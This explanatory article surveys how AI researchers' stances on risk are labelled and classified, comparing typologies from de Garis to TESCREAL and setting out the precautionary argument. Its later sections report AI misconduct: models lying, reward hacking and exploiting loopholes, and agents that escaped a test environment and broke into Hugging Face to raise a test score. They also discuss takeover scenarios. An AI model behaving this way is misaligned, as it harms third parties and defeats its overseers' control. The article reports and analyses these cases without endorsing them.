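# Precautionary, accelerationist and ethics-focused: how AI researchers' stances on risk are classified

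## What does a label such as doomer, accelerationist or AI ethicist describe?

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers disagree about how dangerous the technology is, which of its dangers matter most and how fast companies should develop it. Since 2023, journalists and, to a lesser degree, the researchers themselves have used a few short labels to sort them. In common use, a "doomer" thinks AI may destroy humanity, an "accelerationist" wants companies to build AI faster, and an "AI ethicist" studies harms that AI systems already cause, such as biased decisions about jobs or loans. "Doomer" refers to a forecast, "accelerationist" to a preferred speed and "AI ethicist" mostly to a line of work, so two of the labels can in principle fit the same person.

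A researcher's stance is their combination of beliefs, priorities and policy preferences about the risks of AI. Three broad positions recur in the debate. People who take the precautionary position want developers to slow down, accept limits or prove safety first, because the worst outcomes may be catastrophic. Accelerationists want faster development and fewer restraints, because they think delay does more harm than it prevents. People who take the ethics-focused position would deal first with the harms AI already does, such as discrimination, surveillance and exploited labour. Risk sceptics think others overstate the catastrophic risk, but they differ on how fast development should go.

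### Basic terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. This includes outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, point out that people in AI ethics also call a risk existential when it threatens the existence of a particular person or community.

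Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, though there is no settled threshold. ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia* (2023), a press guide to the factions in the field, describes AGI as being as smart and as capable as a human. The journalist Garrison Lovely, in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, calls AGI "a slippery concept" and gives the usual meaning as technology that can do whatever humans can do, and better. AI could match humans years before it surpasses them, so two researchers who name different dates for AGI may disagree only about the definition.

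AI safety is the research field that tries to keep highly capable AI systems under control and to prevent catastrophic misuse or failure. The phrase took on this meaning fairly recently. It once covered practical matters such as stopping self-driving cars from crashing, as ITPro Today notes. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the field to the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and then to the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which turned their worries into five engineering problems. These include reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing the task, and the problem of supervising a system whose work people cannot easily check. Fear of losing control motivates much of this research. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines loss of control as a scenario in which AI systems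 operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it.

The field of AI ethics studies the fairness, accountability, transparency and social effects of AI systems. According to Roytburg and Miller, fairness researchers look for biases in data and models, accountability researchers ask which person or institution should answer for a harm, and transparency researchers try to make automated decisions understandable to the people they affect. When a system fails, AI safety researchers often suspect that its designers gave it the wrong objective, while AI ethics researchers are more likely to suspect that it has picked up an old inequality and spread it.

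AI safety and AI ethics researchers both use the word alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals and values that its designers or users intend. If a bank's lending model follows the bank's instructions exactly and turns down nearly everyone from a poor district, a safety researcher could reasonably call the model aligned, since it does what its owner wants. An ethics researcher would ask why the owner's wishes should be the standard. Roytburg and Miller say that safety researchers treat alignment as a problem of control, while ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice.

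The names of the fields also carry assumptions. Bristow and colleagues object that limiting "safety" to extinction risk excludes harms such as a biased policing tool misidentifying people. They dislike "ethics" as a name for one side because the other side also argues from moral philosophy. They reject the popular split between "near-term" and "long-term" risks because they expect discrimination to persist for the foreseeable future and think failures of control could do serious harm within a decade.

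### The parts of a stance

A single label runs together at least six things:

1. what a person expects AI to be able to do, and by when
2. which harms they think likely
3. which harms they rank first
4. what pace of development they want
5. what rules they support
6. which field they work in

Knowing one of these gives some information about the others, but less than the labels suggest. For example, people with similar expectations about AGI can disagree about its harms. The ITPro Today guide describes "AGI believers" as people excited about building AGI, some of whom hope they are already on the path to it. Many safety researchers also expect AGI but are much more pessimistic about its consequences.

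People can also agree on how likely two harms are and disagree about which should come first. Suppose two people both put the chance of extinction from AI at 2% and the chance that AI hiring tools will discriminate at close to 100%. One may rank extinction first because everyone would die. The other may rank discrimination first because it hurts people now, especially those least able to protect themselves. Bristow and colleagues connect a focus on extinction with utilitarian values, which give weight to the greatest number of people, including future generations, and a focus on present harms with egalitarian or prioritarian values, which favour people who already carry the heaviest burdens. In their view, values don't explain the whole disagreement, and arguably one root of it is that one group expects uncontrollable AI agents to become possible if development continues, while the other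 thinks this is close to impossible for the foreseeable future.

How fast AI should be developed is another separate question. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team and is among the best-known critics of large language models, has called for "slow AI", according to ITPro Today. Her position on speed is close to that of people who fear AI could cause human extinction, but her reasons are different.

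People who agree about the risks of AI can still favour different policies and work in different fields, as an invented example shows. Mara and Tomas both expect AI to do most office work within ten years. Both think biased decisions are nearly certain and put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at perhaps one in twenty. Both rank the catastrophe as the greater concern, and both want companies to train their largest models more slowly. But Mara wants the state to license every very large training run, while Tomas thinks licences would leave the market to the few companies that can afford the lawyers. He would rather slow developers down by making them pay heavily for any harm their models cause. Mara works on AI safety, studying the inner workings of models, and Tomas works on AI ethics, auditing lending software. A reporter in a hurry would probably call Mara a doomer and Tomas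 an AI ethicist, and miss that they agree about the danger and about how fast to train large models.

Gary Marcus says he is not a doomer, and no other common label fits him well either. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he complains, as a risk sceptic might, that talk of imminent AGI has made AI companies "far more powerful than they deserve to be". But he also wants society to work much harder on AI safety, and he adds that even ten or twenty years would not be a lot of time.

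People who share a label can differ a great deal. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts about how human-level AI might arrive and what could go wrong. Many gave the traditional answer that the main threat is an AI with the wrong goals taking over. But the interviewer met more opposition to the standard views than expected, and concluded that the field is more split on important questions than an outsider might infer. Seventeen interviews are too few to show how common each view is, but they do show that a person's full stance cannot be inferred from the fact that they work in AI safety.

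### How the labels became public

Most of these disagreements are older than 2023. Three events that year gave them a mass audience.

The earliest was the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which the institute, a non-profit that works on existential risk, dates to 22 March 2023. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, signed it on 29 March, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, but did not ask for a halt to AI research in general. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree quickly. During the pause, developers and outside experts were to write shared safety rules for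 independent auditors to check.

The letter's stated concerns come from more than one camp. They include propaganda, the loss of jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace people, and "loss of control of our civilization". The signatories also asked for watermarks on synthetic media and legal liability when AI causes harm, and the first work in the letter's notes is a critique of large language models that Gebru co-wrote. Researchers focused on present harms still replied that the letter gave speculative risks too much attention.

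In *Why They're Worried* (2023), Struckman and Kupiec, two MIT students, asked early signatories what their signatures meant. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 people. Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and most did not foresee the apocalypse that parts of the letter warn about. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi told them he "disagreed with almost every line". Some signed to give developers a justification for being cautious, others to get the attention of regulators or the public. The sample is small and self-selected, and the paper was not peer reviewed. Still, it is direct evidence that a signature is a poor guide to what the signatory privately expects. It would be a mistake to read the institute's count of 31,810 signatories as a count of doomers.

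On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a much shorter statement. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) reproduces its single sentence, which declares that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not. The organisers kept the text short on purpose because, according to the preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. Signing commits a person to taking one harm seriously and giving it high priority, but the text is too short to address when AGI will arrive, how fast companies should go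 or what the law should require. The head of an AI company could therefore sign it in good faith and continue building AI.

On Friday 17 November 2023 four of the six members of OpenAI's board fired Altman, who returned as chief executive within days. The day after the firing, Fortune (2023) called the exact cause unclear but reported an early theory linking it to an industry schism between "accelerationists" and "doomers". Axios' *The culture clash behind OpenAI's CEO firing* (2023) similarly suggested that the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, may have persuaded the outside board members that Altman was moving too fast. A month later Quillette's *To Accelerate or Decelerate AI That Is the Question* (2023) recounted a more lurid version, in which "decelerationists" from the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do the most good with the resources they have, voted the accelerationists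 out. The Economist's *Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split in the tech world* called the two sides doomers and "boomers", and applied the words to companies as well as people. Doomers were well-funded early movers with proprietary models, while boomers were more often firms trying to catch up.

The theory that Altman was fired in a clash between doomers and accelerationists now looks weak. The board said at the time, as Axios reported, that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises a later account by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, also describes a board that had come to distrust him. Ideology may have played some part, but it explains at most part of the firing, and the press cast Altman as the chief accelerationist even though he had signed the extinction statement six months before.

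### Who uses which label

Many people in the community known as doomers would rather call themselves advocates of AI safety, Lovely writes in the MIT Technology Review article that Obsolete excerpts. The word "doomer" is used mostly by outsiders, often opponents. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became the Trump administration's AI czar, declared, "The Doomer narratives were wrong." By 2026, according to an interview summary by Zershaaneh Qureshi, "doomer" had become the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley. "Decel", short for decelerationist, is used in much the same way, and Infonomena's *Disaster Altruism and the Weekend Revolution at OpenAI* pairs the two as "decels and doomers".

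Some people, however, proudly call themselves "accelerationists". The investor Marc Andreessen does, as Prospect reports, and Bristow and colleagues list "e/acc", for effective accelerationism, among the identities in the debate. "AI ethics" is the ordinary name of a research field and has appeared in the names of company teams. Two critics, Gebru and the scholar Émile Torres, coined TESCREAL, an acronym for a bundle of ideologies that runs from transhumanism to longtermism, the view that people in the far future count as much as people alive today. Andreessen has cheerfully adopted this label too. Prospect applies it to both doomers and accelerationists, so it does not follow the division the press favours.

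Even people who use "doomer" without malice mean different things by it. *Some reasons to not say doomer* contrasts an initial assumption, that a doomer puts the chance of disaster at 80% or more, with the variety of other definitions a few people gave at a party. The post recommends "AI pessimist" for those who think a bad outcome quite likely and "AI concerned" for those who only think it worth worrying about. If a doomer is anyone who thinks AI could cause extinction and that the world should act on the risk, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all qualified in May 2023. A narrower definition, limited to people who expect extinction, excludes most of the pause-letter signatories who answered Struckman and Kupiec.

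## Which typologies have been proposed?

Typologies of stances on AI risk group people by how they answer a chosen question. Writers have used several questions, such as whether humanity should build superhuman machines at all, who should carry the burden of proof, when AGI will arrive and how likely extinction is. The choice of question largely determines who is grouped together and whether researchers who work on bias are included at all. Most of these writers relied on their own impressions of the debate. Severin Field's survey of AI experts, which found two clusters, is one of the few attempts to derive the groups from data.

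### Schemes from before the chatbots

Hugo de Garis (1989), himself an AI researcher, predicted in *What If AI Succeeds?* that the question of who or what should be the dominant species on the planet would dominate twenty-first-century politics. He called for a world conference on what he named the "artilect debate". An artilect is an artificial intellect far beyond the human level. By August 1997, he was calling those who want to create such machines Cosmists and those who oppose them Terrans, according to Finney's (1997) mailing-list post about a Wired interview with him, *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*.

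The fullest short statement of the scheme is de Garis's *The Artilect War*, a conference paper based on his 2005 book. His Cosmists regard building artilects as humanity's destiny and as a kind of scientist's religion. They also expect commercial and military rivalry to make the development of artilects impossible to stop. His Terrans fear that artilects will come to see people as pests and wipe them out. They argue that nobody could predict the behaviour of machines this complex, and that the Cosmists would be risking other people's lives without their consent. A third camp, the Cyborgs, want to become artilects by adding components to their own brains. Terrans would count Cyborgs as Cosmists, because Terrans see little difference between a heavily augmented person and an artilect. De Garis expects the dispute to end in a war that kills billions.

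De Garis bases his claim of a deep split on votes he held at the end of his talks. He usually asked the audience whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk that they might decide to destroy it, and the result was typically between 60/40 and 40/60. He took this as a sign of bitterness to come, but he also noticed that most people, himself included, were highly ambivalent. The even split is weak evidence of polarisation, because a yes-or-no vote will divide even an ambivalent audience into two camps.

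Both of de Garis's main camps assume that godlike machines, or artilects, are possible. The scheme therefore has no place for a researcher who audits lending software or who thinks artilects are a fantasy. De Garis was also not a neutral observer. When he wrote the paper, he was directing a project to build an artificial brain out of 15,000 evolved neural network modules, and the encyclopedia article *Hugo de Garis* reports that he sided with the Cosmists after arguing both sides in his book.

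The contrast between precautionary and proactionary principles applies to technology in general. Under the precautionary principle, which comes from environmental policy, regulators may act against a serious threat before the science is certain. In stronger versions, the developer has to prove that a product is safe. Max More, a philosopher and a founder of the transhumanist movement, proposed the proactionary principle in response in 2004. He wanted regulators to also consider the harms of each restriction, including the benefits people lose, and to protect the freedom to experiment. The sociologist Steve Fuller, who also took the proactionary side, later argued that this division would replace left and right as the main one in politics.

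This scheme sorts people by how they would act under uncertainty, whatever the size of the possible harm. Someone who wants a bank to show that its software treats applicants fairly before using it is precautionary in More's sense, and so is someone who wants proof that a new model can't escape human control. The scheme can therefore include researchers who work on bias, but it groups them with people who fear extinction.

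In *Life 3.0* (2017), Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, classifies views on AI by two questions: when, if ever, will AI reach the human level, and will that be good? "Digital utopians" expect human-level AI and are confident that it will be good. "Techno-sceptics" think it is too far away to worry about. Members of what he calls the beneficial-AI movement, his own group, think it could come this century and that the outcome depends on safety work done beforehand. He also includes "Luddites", who are sure the outcome will be bad and oppose the technology.

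Tegmark's two questions separate digital utopians from techno-sceptics, who are both unworried but for opposite reasons. A single scale of worry would have put them at the same point. However, neither question is about harms from ordinary software, so a bias researcher who doubts that AGI is near would count as a techno-sceptic, along with engineers who see little wrong with AI at all.

### The factions of 2023

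After ChatGPT's release, people proposed typologies to explain a public argument already under way. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023), an essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, sorts people by the dangers they stress, the vocabulary they use and the interests they may be serving. "Doomsayers" talk about safety and existential risk, and include Hinton and Bengio. "Reformers", who include Cathy O'Neil, Safiya Umoja Noble and Rumman Chowdhury, talk about ethics or integrity and want regulators to deal with racist policing, biased hiring software and badly paid data work. "Warriors" talk about national security and competition, above all with China.

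Schneier and Sanders give researchers on bias their own faction but have no separate one for accelerationists. They place Reid Hoffman, an AI investor who called for accelerating technology, among the warriors. They also place Altman there, because he was asking for rules against criminals and terrorists that would be expensive for smaller rivals to follow. The warriors therefore include people who want fewer rules and people who want more. Altman would also count as a doomsayer, because he signed the extinction statement.

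In the essay, Schneier and Sanders say they agree with the reformers, whose concerns they call well documented and urgent, and describe the doomsayers as making a misguided bet with everyone's future. They also observe that many leading reformers are women, people of colour or LGBTQ, but concede that they have no census to support this.

A scheme posted on the web forum LessWrong in the same year also has three groups, sorted by their biggest worry. "Doomers" worry most about the end of the world. "Boosters" worry that regulation and panic will stop AI from saving the world. "Realists", or "pragmatists", worry about what powerful people will do with AI. Gebru, Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell are realists under this scheme.

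What makes the scheme interesting is its claim about alliances. On almost every important issue, two of the groups side against the third:

- doomers and realists agree that AI poses serious risks, which boosters play down
- realists and boosters agree that extinction should not be a big worry now
- doomers and boosters agree that AGI may arrive within a few years, which realists doubt

If these alliances are real, the three groups are hard to place on one line, because whichever group is in the middle, the other two unite against it on some issue. With the realists in the middle, for example, the two ends unite against them over AGI. However, the pairings are one person's impressions, and a proper test needs data on what individuals believe.

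The Munk Debate of 2023, a public debate in Toronto, fits the pattern well. Bengio and Tegmark argued that AI research poses an existential threat. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Mitchell opposed them but agreed with each other on little else. LeCun treated the risks as engineering problems that people would solve. Mitchell doubted that AI could become an existential threat in the near term and pointed to job losses and disinformation.

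Readers quickly found gaps in the scheme. The realist category groups Gebru, who worries about large technology companies, with national-security writers who mainly worry about China. The scheme has no obvious place for Altman, Amodei or Hassabis, who warn of catastrophe while building the technology. One reader suggested scoring people separately on concern about extinction and concern about power, since Bengio seems worried about both. Another complained that calling one group "realist" prejudges the argument. The proposer accepted much of this and wondered whether a two-by-two table might work better.

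*Three camps in AI x-risk discussions* is narrower, sorting experts only by their view of existential risk ("x-risk"). Its author calls the scheme very oversimplified. "Doomers" think AI will almost certainly destroy us and often put the probability above 95%. Many believe that general intelligence has some "secret sauce", and that an AI that acquired it would almost immediately far surpass people and defeat every current method of control. "Worriers" take the risk seriously for various reasons, with estimates from under 0.1% to over 90%. "Dismissers" think policy should ignore the risk.

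With a range that wide, we can infer little about a person's forecast from the label "worrier", and even less about the policies they support. Some worriers want to push ahead with AGI research in order to learn how to control it, while others call this reckless. The dismissers are just as mixed, and include people who think control will be easy, people who oppose government intervention on principle, people who wouldn't mind machines replacing us, and people who say that talk of extinction distracts from current harms. Many ethics-focused researchers would fall into that last group, so the scheme classifies them by what they reject rather than what they work on. It has no category for a fairness researcher who has never taken a view on extinction.

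Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, has the simplest scheme, which divides people into accelerationists and decelerationists based only on how fast they want AI to develop. It therefore groups Gebru, who calls for slow AI, with Yudkowsky, who wants advanced AI research stopped. Thierer himself fits the accelerationist camp, as he has long argued for "permissionless innovation", the idea that people should be free to try new technologies by default. Salon (2024) used a similar pair of labels, doomers and accelerationists, but sorted people by what they expect from AGI. Doomers expect it to kill everyone unless someone first works out how to make it safe, while accelerationists expect it to bring a utopia by default.

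### Doomers and accelerationists as one family

Some critics think the fight between doomers and accelerationists hides what the two camps have in common. According to RNS's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), Émile Torres saw the division as ultimately a disagreement between related groups, even after a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's San Francisco home in April 2026.

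Torres and Gebru's name for the family is TESCREAL. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (2023), Torres goes through the letters:

- transhumanism, the project of re-engineering people into something better
- extropianism, an early organised form of transhumanism
- singularitarianism, the belief that technological change will outrun human understanding and bring about a new era
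- cosmism, which in its modern form looks forward to people merging with machines and spreading through space
- rationalism, a community that grew up around LessWrong and tries to improve people's reasoning
- effective altruism
- longtermism

Torres then places people within the TESCREAL bundle on a range from doomers such as Yudkowsky to accelerationists such as Andreessen. In between are moderates such as the Future of Life Institute, which asked only for a pause. The scheme therefore includes a range from precaution to acceleration, but researchers who work on bias are not on it. Gebru and Torres are outside the bundle, as its critics. Ethan Zuckerman, who uses the acronym in Prospect, similarly separates questions of justice, equity and representation from both camps.

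The best evidence for common roots concerns particular people. Torres reports that Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom were in the early extropian movement. Yudkowsky went on to found LessWrong, effective altruism drew on the community that formed there, and longtermism came out of effective altruism. Jaan Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory, and co-founded the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the pause letter.

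The two camps also share a picture of the future. Andreessen hopes AI will help achieve interstellar travel. When Yudkowsky was asked how many deaths would be acceptable to prevent AGI, he answered that enough people should survive to preserve a chance of "reaching the stars someday". In *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite* (Tribune, 2025), Torres traces both camps to the idea of the singularity, in which superintelligence either makes us immortal and gives us everything we want, or destroys us because we fail to control it.

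The most contentious evidence is about eugenics. Torres points out that Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, and that Bostrom listed less intellectually gifted people having more children as a possible existential risk. People of Color in Tech (2023) reports Torres's view that all seven belief systems descend from the first wave of Anglo-American eugenics. Huxley's career and Bostrom's remark are reasonable grounds for criticising transhumanism, but they are much weaker evidence of why a machine-learning researcher in 2026 fears AI or wants more of it.

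It is also hard to tell who counts as a TESCREAList. Torres's Truthdig essay first defines one as someone who endorses most or all of the bundle, and later, much more broadly, as anyone "linked to more than one" of the ideologies. When Bengio wrote about rogue AI in May 2023 and cited Bostrom, Gebru tweeted that he had "FULLY" aligned himself with the bundle, as People of Color in Tech reports. Writing about a danger and citing a philosopher who also wrote about it is weak evidence that someone holds an ideology. Globaia's digest of Gebru and Torres's academic paper is more careful. It says that not everyone linked to these ideologies holds all the views described, that many people who work on AI don't realize how close they are to the ideologies, and that the claim is about the ideas driving the race to AGI. On that reading, TESCREAL is a theory about a movement's ideas and can't be used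 to classify individual researchers.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan accepts part of the case. Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon get very strange, that AI will do much to shape it, and that intelligent beings descended from humanity can and should spread to the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in voting and free speech. But Brennan denies that these shared assumptions amount to a single creed. An effective altruist can worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism, and many people who work on AI have never heard of any of these ideologies.

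Brennan also argues that the real disagreement between Torres and longtermists is about facts. On this view, people who think AI might wipe us out within 30 years will worry about it whatever they believe about the far future, while people who don't will worry more about climate change. This seems right about the fear itself, since people don't need a theory about future generations to object to dying. The argument works less well for more extreme conclusions, such as accepting enormous numbers of deaths so long as civilisation can recover, because these depend heavily on how much weight someone gives to future generations. Brennan isn't neutral either, as the essay was published in Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism.

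Brennan notes that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Torres is therefore close to Yudkowsky and very far from Andreessen on how fast AI should be developed. The TESCREAL scheme still groups Yudkowsky with Andreessen and excludes Torres, because it classifies people by the future they hope for.

James Hughes, who runs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and the researcher Eli Sennesh are harsher, calling the acronym a conspiracy theory that lumps together philosophies with incompatible tenets. Both are left-wing futurists who want to rescue some of these ideas, and they were still arguing against the acronym on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025). "Conspiracy theory" is an overstatement, because the links between Bostrom, Yudkowsky and several of these movements are public record, and pointing them out does not require a secret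 plot. The complaint about lumping is stronger, and Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, gives it some support by saying that he has never met a cosmist.

*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology* applies Gebru and Torres's method to their own critique. It argues that their talk of a secular religion echoes theological and political arguments of the early and mid twentieth century, and so has a narrow ancestry of its own. If ancestry were enough to discredit an idea, it would discredit both sides' ideas. Tracing a belief's ancestry can explain why it appeals to someone without settling whether AI is dangerous.

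*The AI Con* (2025), by the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, groups people who predict doom from AI with people who want to accelerate it, according to a summary in *Humanity's Gambit*. On this account, both camps treat advanced AI as godlike and as the most important thing happening in the world, and they differ only about what it will do to us. Bender and Hanna think godlike AI is a fantasy. They would rather discuss the energy data centres use, the mining of raw materials for chips and the concentration of wealth.

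This claim is easier to defend than the one about TESCREAL, since it needs only a shared belief about what AI could become. De Garis's scheme and the alliance of doomers and boosters over AGI are both based on that belief. But people who agree that something is powerful can hold almost any view about what to do with it. Engineers who built nuclear power stations and protesters who marched against them agreed that splitting atoms releases a lot of energy, but they didn't belong to the same movement.

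*Humanity's Gambit*, which is sympathetic to the doomers, also argues that it is a mistake to rule out godlike AI, and asks Bender and Hanna's side to allow for the chance that AI will be unlike any earlier technology. One commenter there proposed the opposite grouping, with doomers close to ethicists. The commenter reasoned that if the doomers are right, the industry is spending vast resources on a doomsday machine, and an ethicist would also say that the money should go to something useful. The author replied on Bender and Hanna's behalf that the doomers' near-reverence for AI feeds the accelerationists' excitement. That may be true, but what doomers say can help accelerationists even if the two groups don't share the same aims.

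### The schemes side by side

| Scheme | What it sorts by | Types | Where researchers on bias go | Its authors' own side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Garis, 1989–2008 | Whether to build godlike machines | Two, or three with Cyborgs | Nowhere | Cosmist |
| More and Fuller, from 2004 | How to act under uncertainty | Two | With the precautionary, if they want proof of safety first | Proactionary |
| Tegmark, 2017 | When AGI will come and whether it will be good | Three, plus Luddites | Nowhere, or with techno-sceptics if they doubt AGI | Beneficial-AI movement |
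| Schneier and Sanders, 2023 | Dangers stressed, vocabulary and interests | Three | Reformers | Reformers |
| Three-sided debate, 2023 | Biggest worry | Three | Realists | None declared |
| *Three camps in AI x-risk discussions* | View of existential risk | Three | With dismissers, if they call the risk a distraction | None declared |
| Thierer | Preferred speed | Two | With decelerationists, if they want limits | Accelerationist |
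| Gebru and Torres, from 2023 | Shared ideology | One family with a range inside it | Outside, as critics | Critics of the family |
| Bender and Hanna, 2025 | Belief in godlike AI | Two camps treated as one | Outside, as critics | Critics of both camps |

Only Schneier and Sanders and the three-sided scheme give ethics-focused researchers their own type. De Garis and Tegmark have no ethics-focused category. The typologies of More, Fuller and Thierer can include these researchers only by ignoring which harm they care about, and the three-camps scheme can include them only by classifying their views on a harm they don't study. Gebru, Torres, Bender and Hanna judge the other two positions from the ethics-focused one, so they don't classify their own views.

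Participants in the dispute proposed seven of the nine schemes, and the names they chose reflect their positions. Tegmark calls his own movement "beneficial", while Schneier and Sanders call the people they agree with "reformers" and their opponents "doomsayers".

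## What do researchers who favour precaution argue?

Researchers who take the precautionary position disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and what governments should do about it. Their case for caution, however, usually follows the same steps:

1. AI systems far more capable than people may arrive soon.
2. Nobody can yet reliably set the goals of such a system, or check what they are.
3. Some failures would be permanent.
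4. Competition discourages developers from taking care.
5. Developers should therefore wait for evidence of safety before building such systems.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues make one of the fullest recent cases for precaution in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded. They want governments to forbid the development of superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, until someone knows how to make it safe.

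### The four premises

The claim that very capable systems may come soon rests partly on recent progress. Scher and colleagues point out that in about five years, AI went from being unable to hold a conversation to solving hard exam questions. Progress could speed up if AI takes over AI research, because each generation of systems could then help to build a better one, a process called recursive self-improvement.

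For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies, and critics such as François Chollet expect diminishing returns to prevent it. The interviewers had invited 182 people and found ten of the 25 through personal contacts and recommendations, so the result is a poor estimate of opinion across the field. But the premise is only that such systems may come soon, which even a researcher who thinks this fairly unlikely can accept.

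The worry about goals comes from how developers make AI models. An automated training process adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well, and nobody can read a goal off those numbers or edit one in by hand. Developers have also failed to solve easier problems. Users can still trick models into producing forbidden output, and models sometimes lie or exploit loopholes in a task. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, says researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

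In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Nobody had told them to attack the company. The break-in is good evidence that developers can't fully control current models, but weaker evidence about what a superintelligence would do. Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic say that more powerful models follow users' intentions better most of the time, although their lapses can do more damage.

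Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive many of the dangers of advanced AI, including economic upheaval, war and new biological weapons, but could not recover from AI systems that permanently took power away from people. Such systems might also kill everyone, deliberately or as a side effect of pursuing another goal. Engineers usually make a technology safer by studying its accidents, which would be impossible if the first serious accident killed everyone.

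Dario Amodei's most immediate fear is of a disaster people could recover from. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The premise about permanent failure therefore concerns systems more powerful than those he expects within the year.

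Axios describes the competition between companies as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies would both be better off if both slowed down. A company that slows alone loses customers to its rival, and one that races alone gains a lead. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off.

The problem may be easier for companies that would willingly slow down once they were sure their rivals had too, since they mainly need a way to check on them. Penalties become necessary when a company would cheat even on rivals who kept their word. Countries face the same problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

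### Why wait?

Someone could accept all four premises and still think developers should carry on, because waiting has downsides too, as accelerationists emphasise. Precautionary researchers justify waiting in two ways, and often mix them.

One argument uses expected value, which weighs each possible outcome by its probability. Suppose that a five-year delay would lower the chance of human extinction from 10% to 8%. With 8 billion people alive, that would save 160 million lives on average. Suppose also that AI would have saved 10 million lives a year through better medicine, so the delay would lead to 50 million more deaths. On these invented numbers, waiting is better. But if the delay lowered the risk only from 10% to 9.5%, it would save 40 million lives on average, fewer than the 50 million lost, and developers should go ahead.

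Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how much it reduces the risk, rather than on how large the risk was to begin with. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 50% could, without contradiction, oppose a delay that would not lower it. If future generations count, even a tiny reduction is worth a long wait, since extinction would prevent all of them from existing.

Amodei uses similar reasoning to explain why he thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 but wants a slowdown now. He asks what researchers would have done with the extra time, since the models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way. He compares studying alignment risks in those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models would teach researchers far more, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His forecast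 of what safety research would achieve in that time could be wrong even if he is right about the danger.

The other justification is the stronger form of the precautionary principle, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. A regulator who follows it doesn't need to estimate the chance of disaster. This is useful when experts have no agreed way to calculate it, as with superintelligence, which nobody has built.

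The standard objection, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made well known, is that a strong precautionary principle can forbid every option. A regulator who must block anything that might do serious harm would have to block a powerful AI system for medical research, because it might escape control. The regulator would also have to forbid delaying the system, because patients might die waiting for cures.

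One reply is to limit the principle to irreversible catastrophes. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a version for cases where people lack reliable probabilities, have relatively little to gain beyond what a cautious choice would secure, and face a realistic possibility of an unacceptable outcome. Applied to AI, this limit puts preventing the escape ahead of getting the cure sooner. A delay is terrible for the people who die without the cure, but researchers can still find it later, whereas extinction is permanent.

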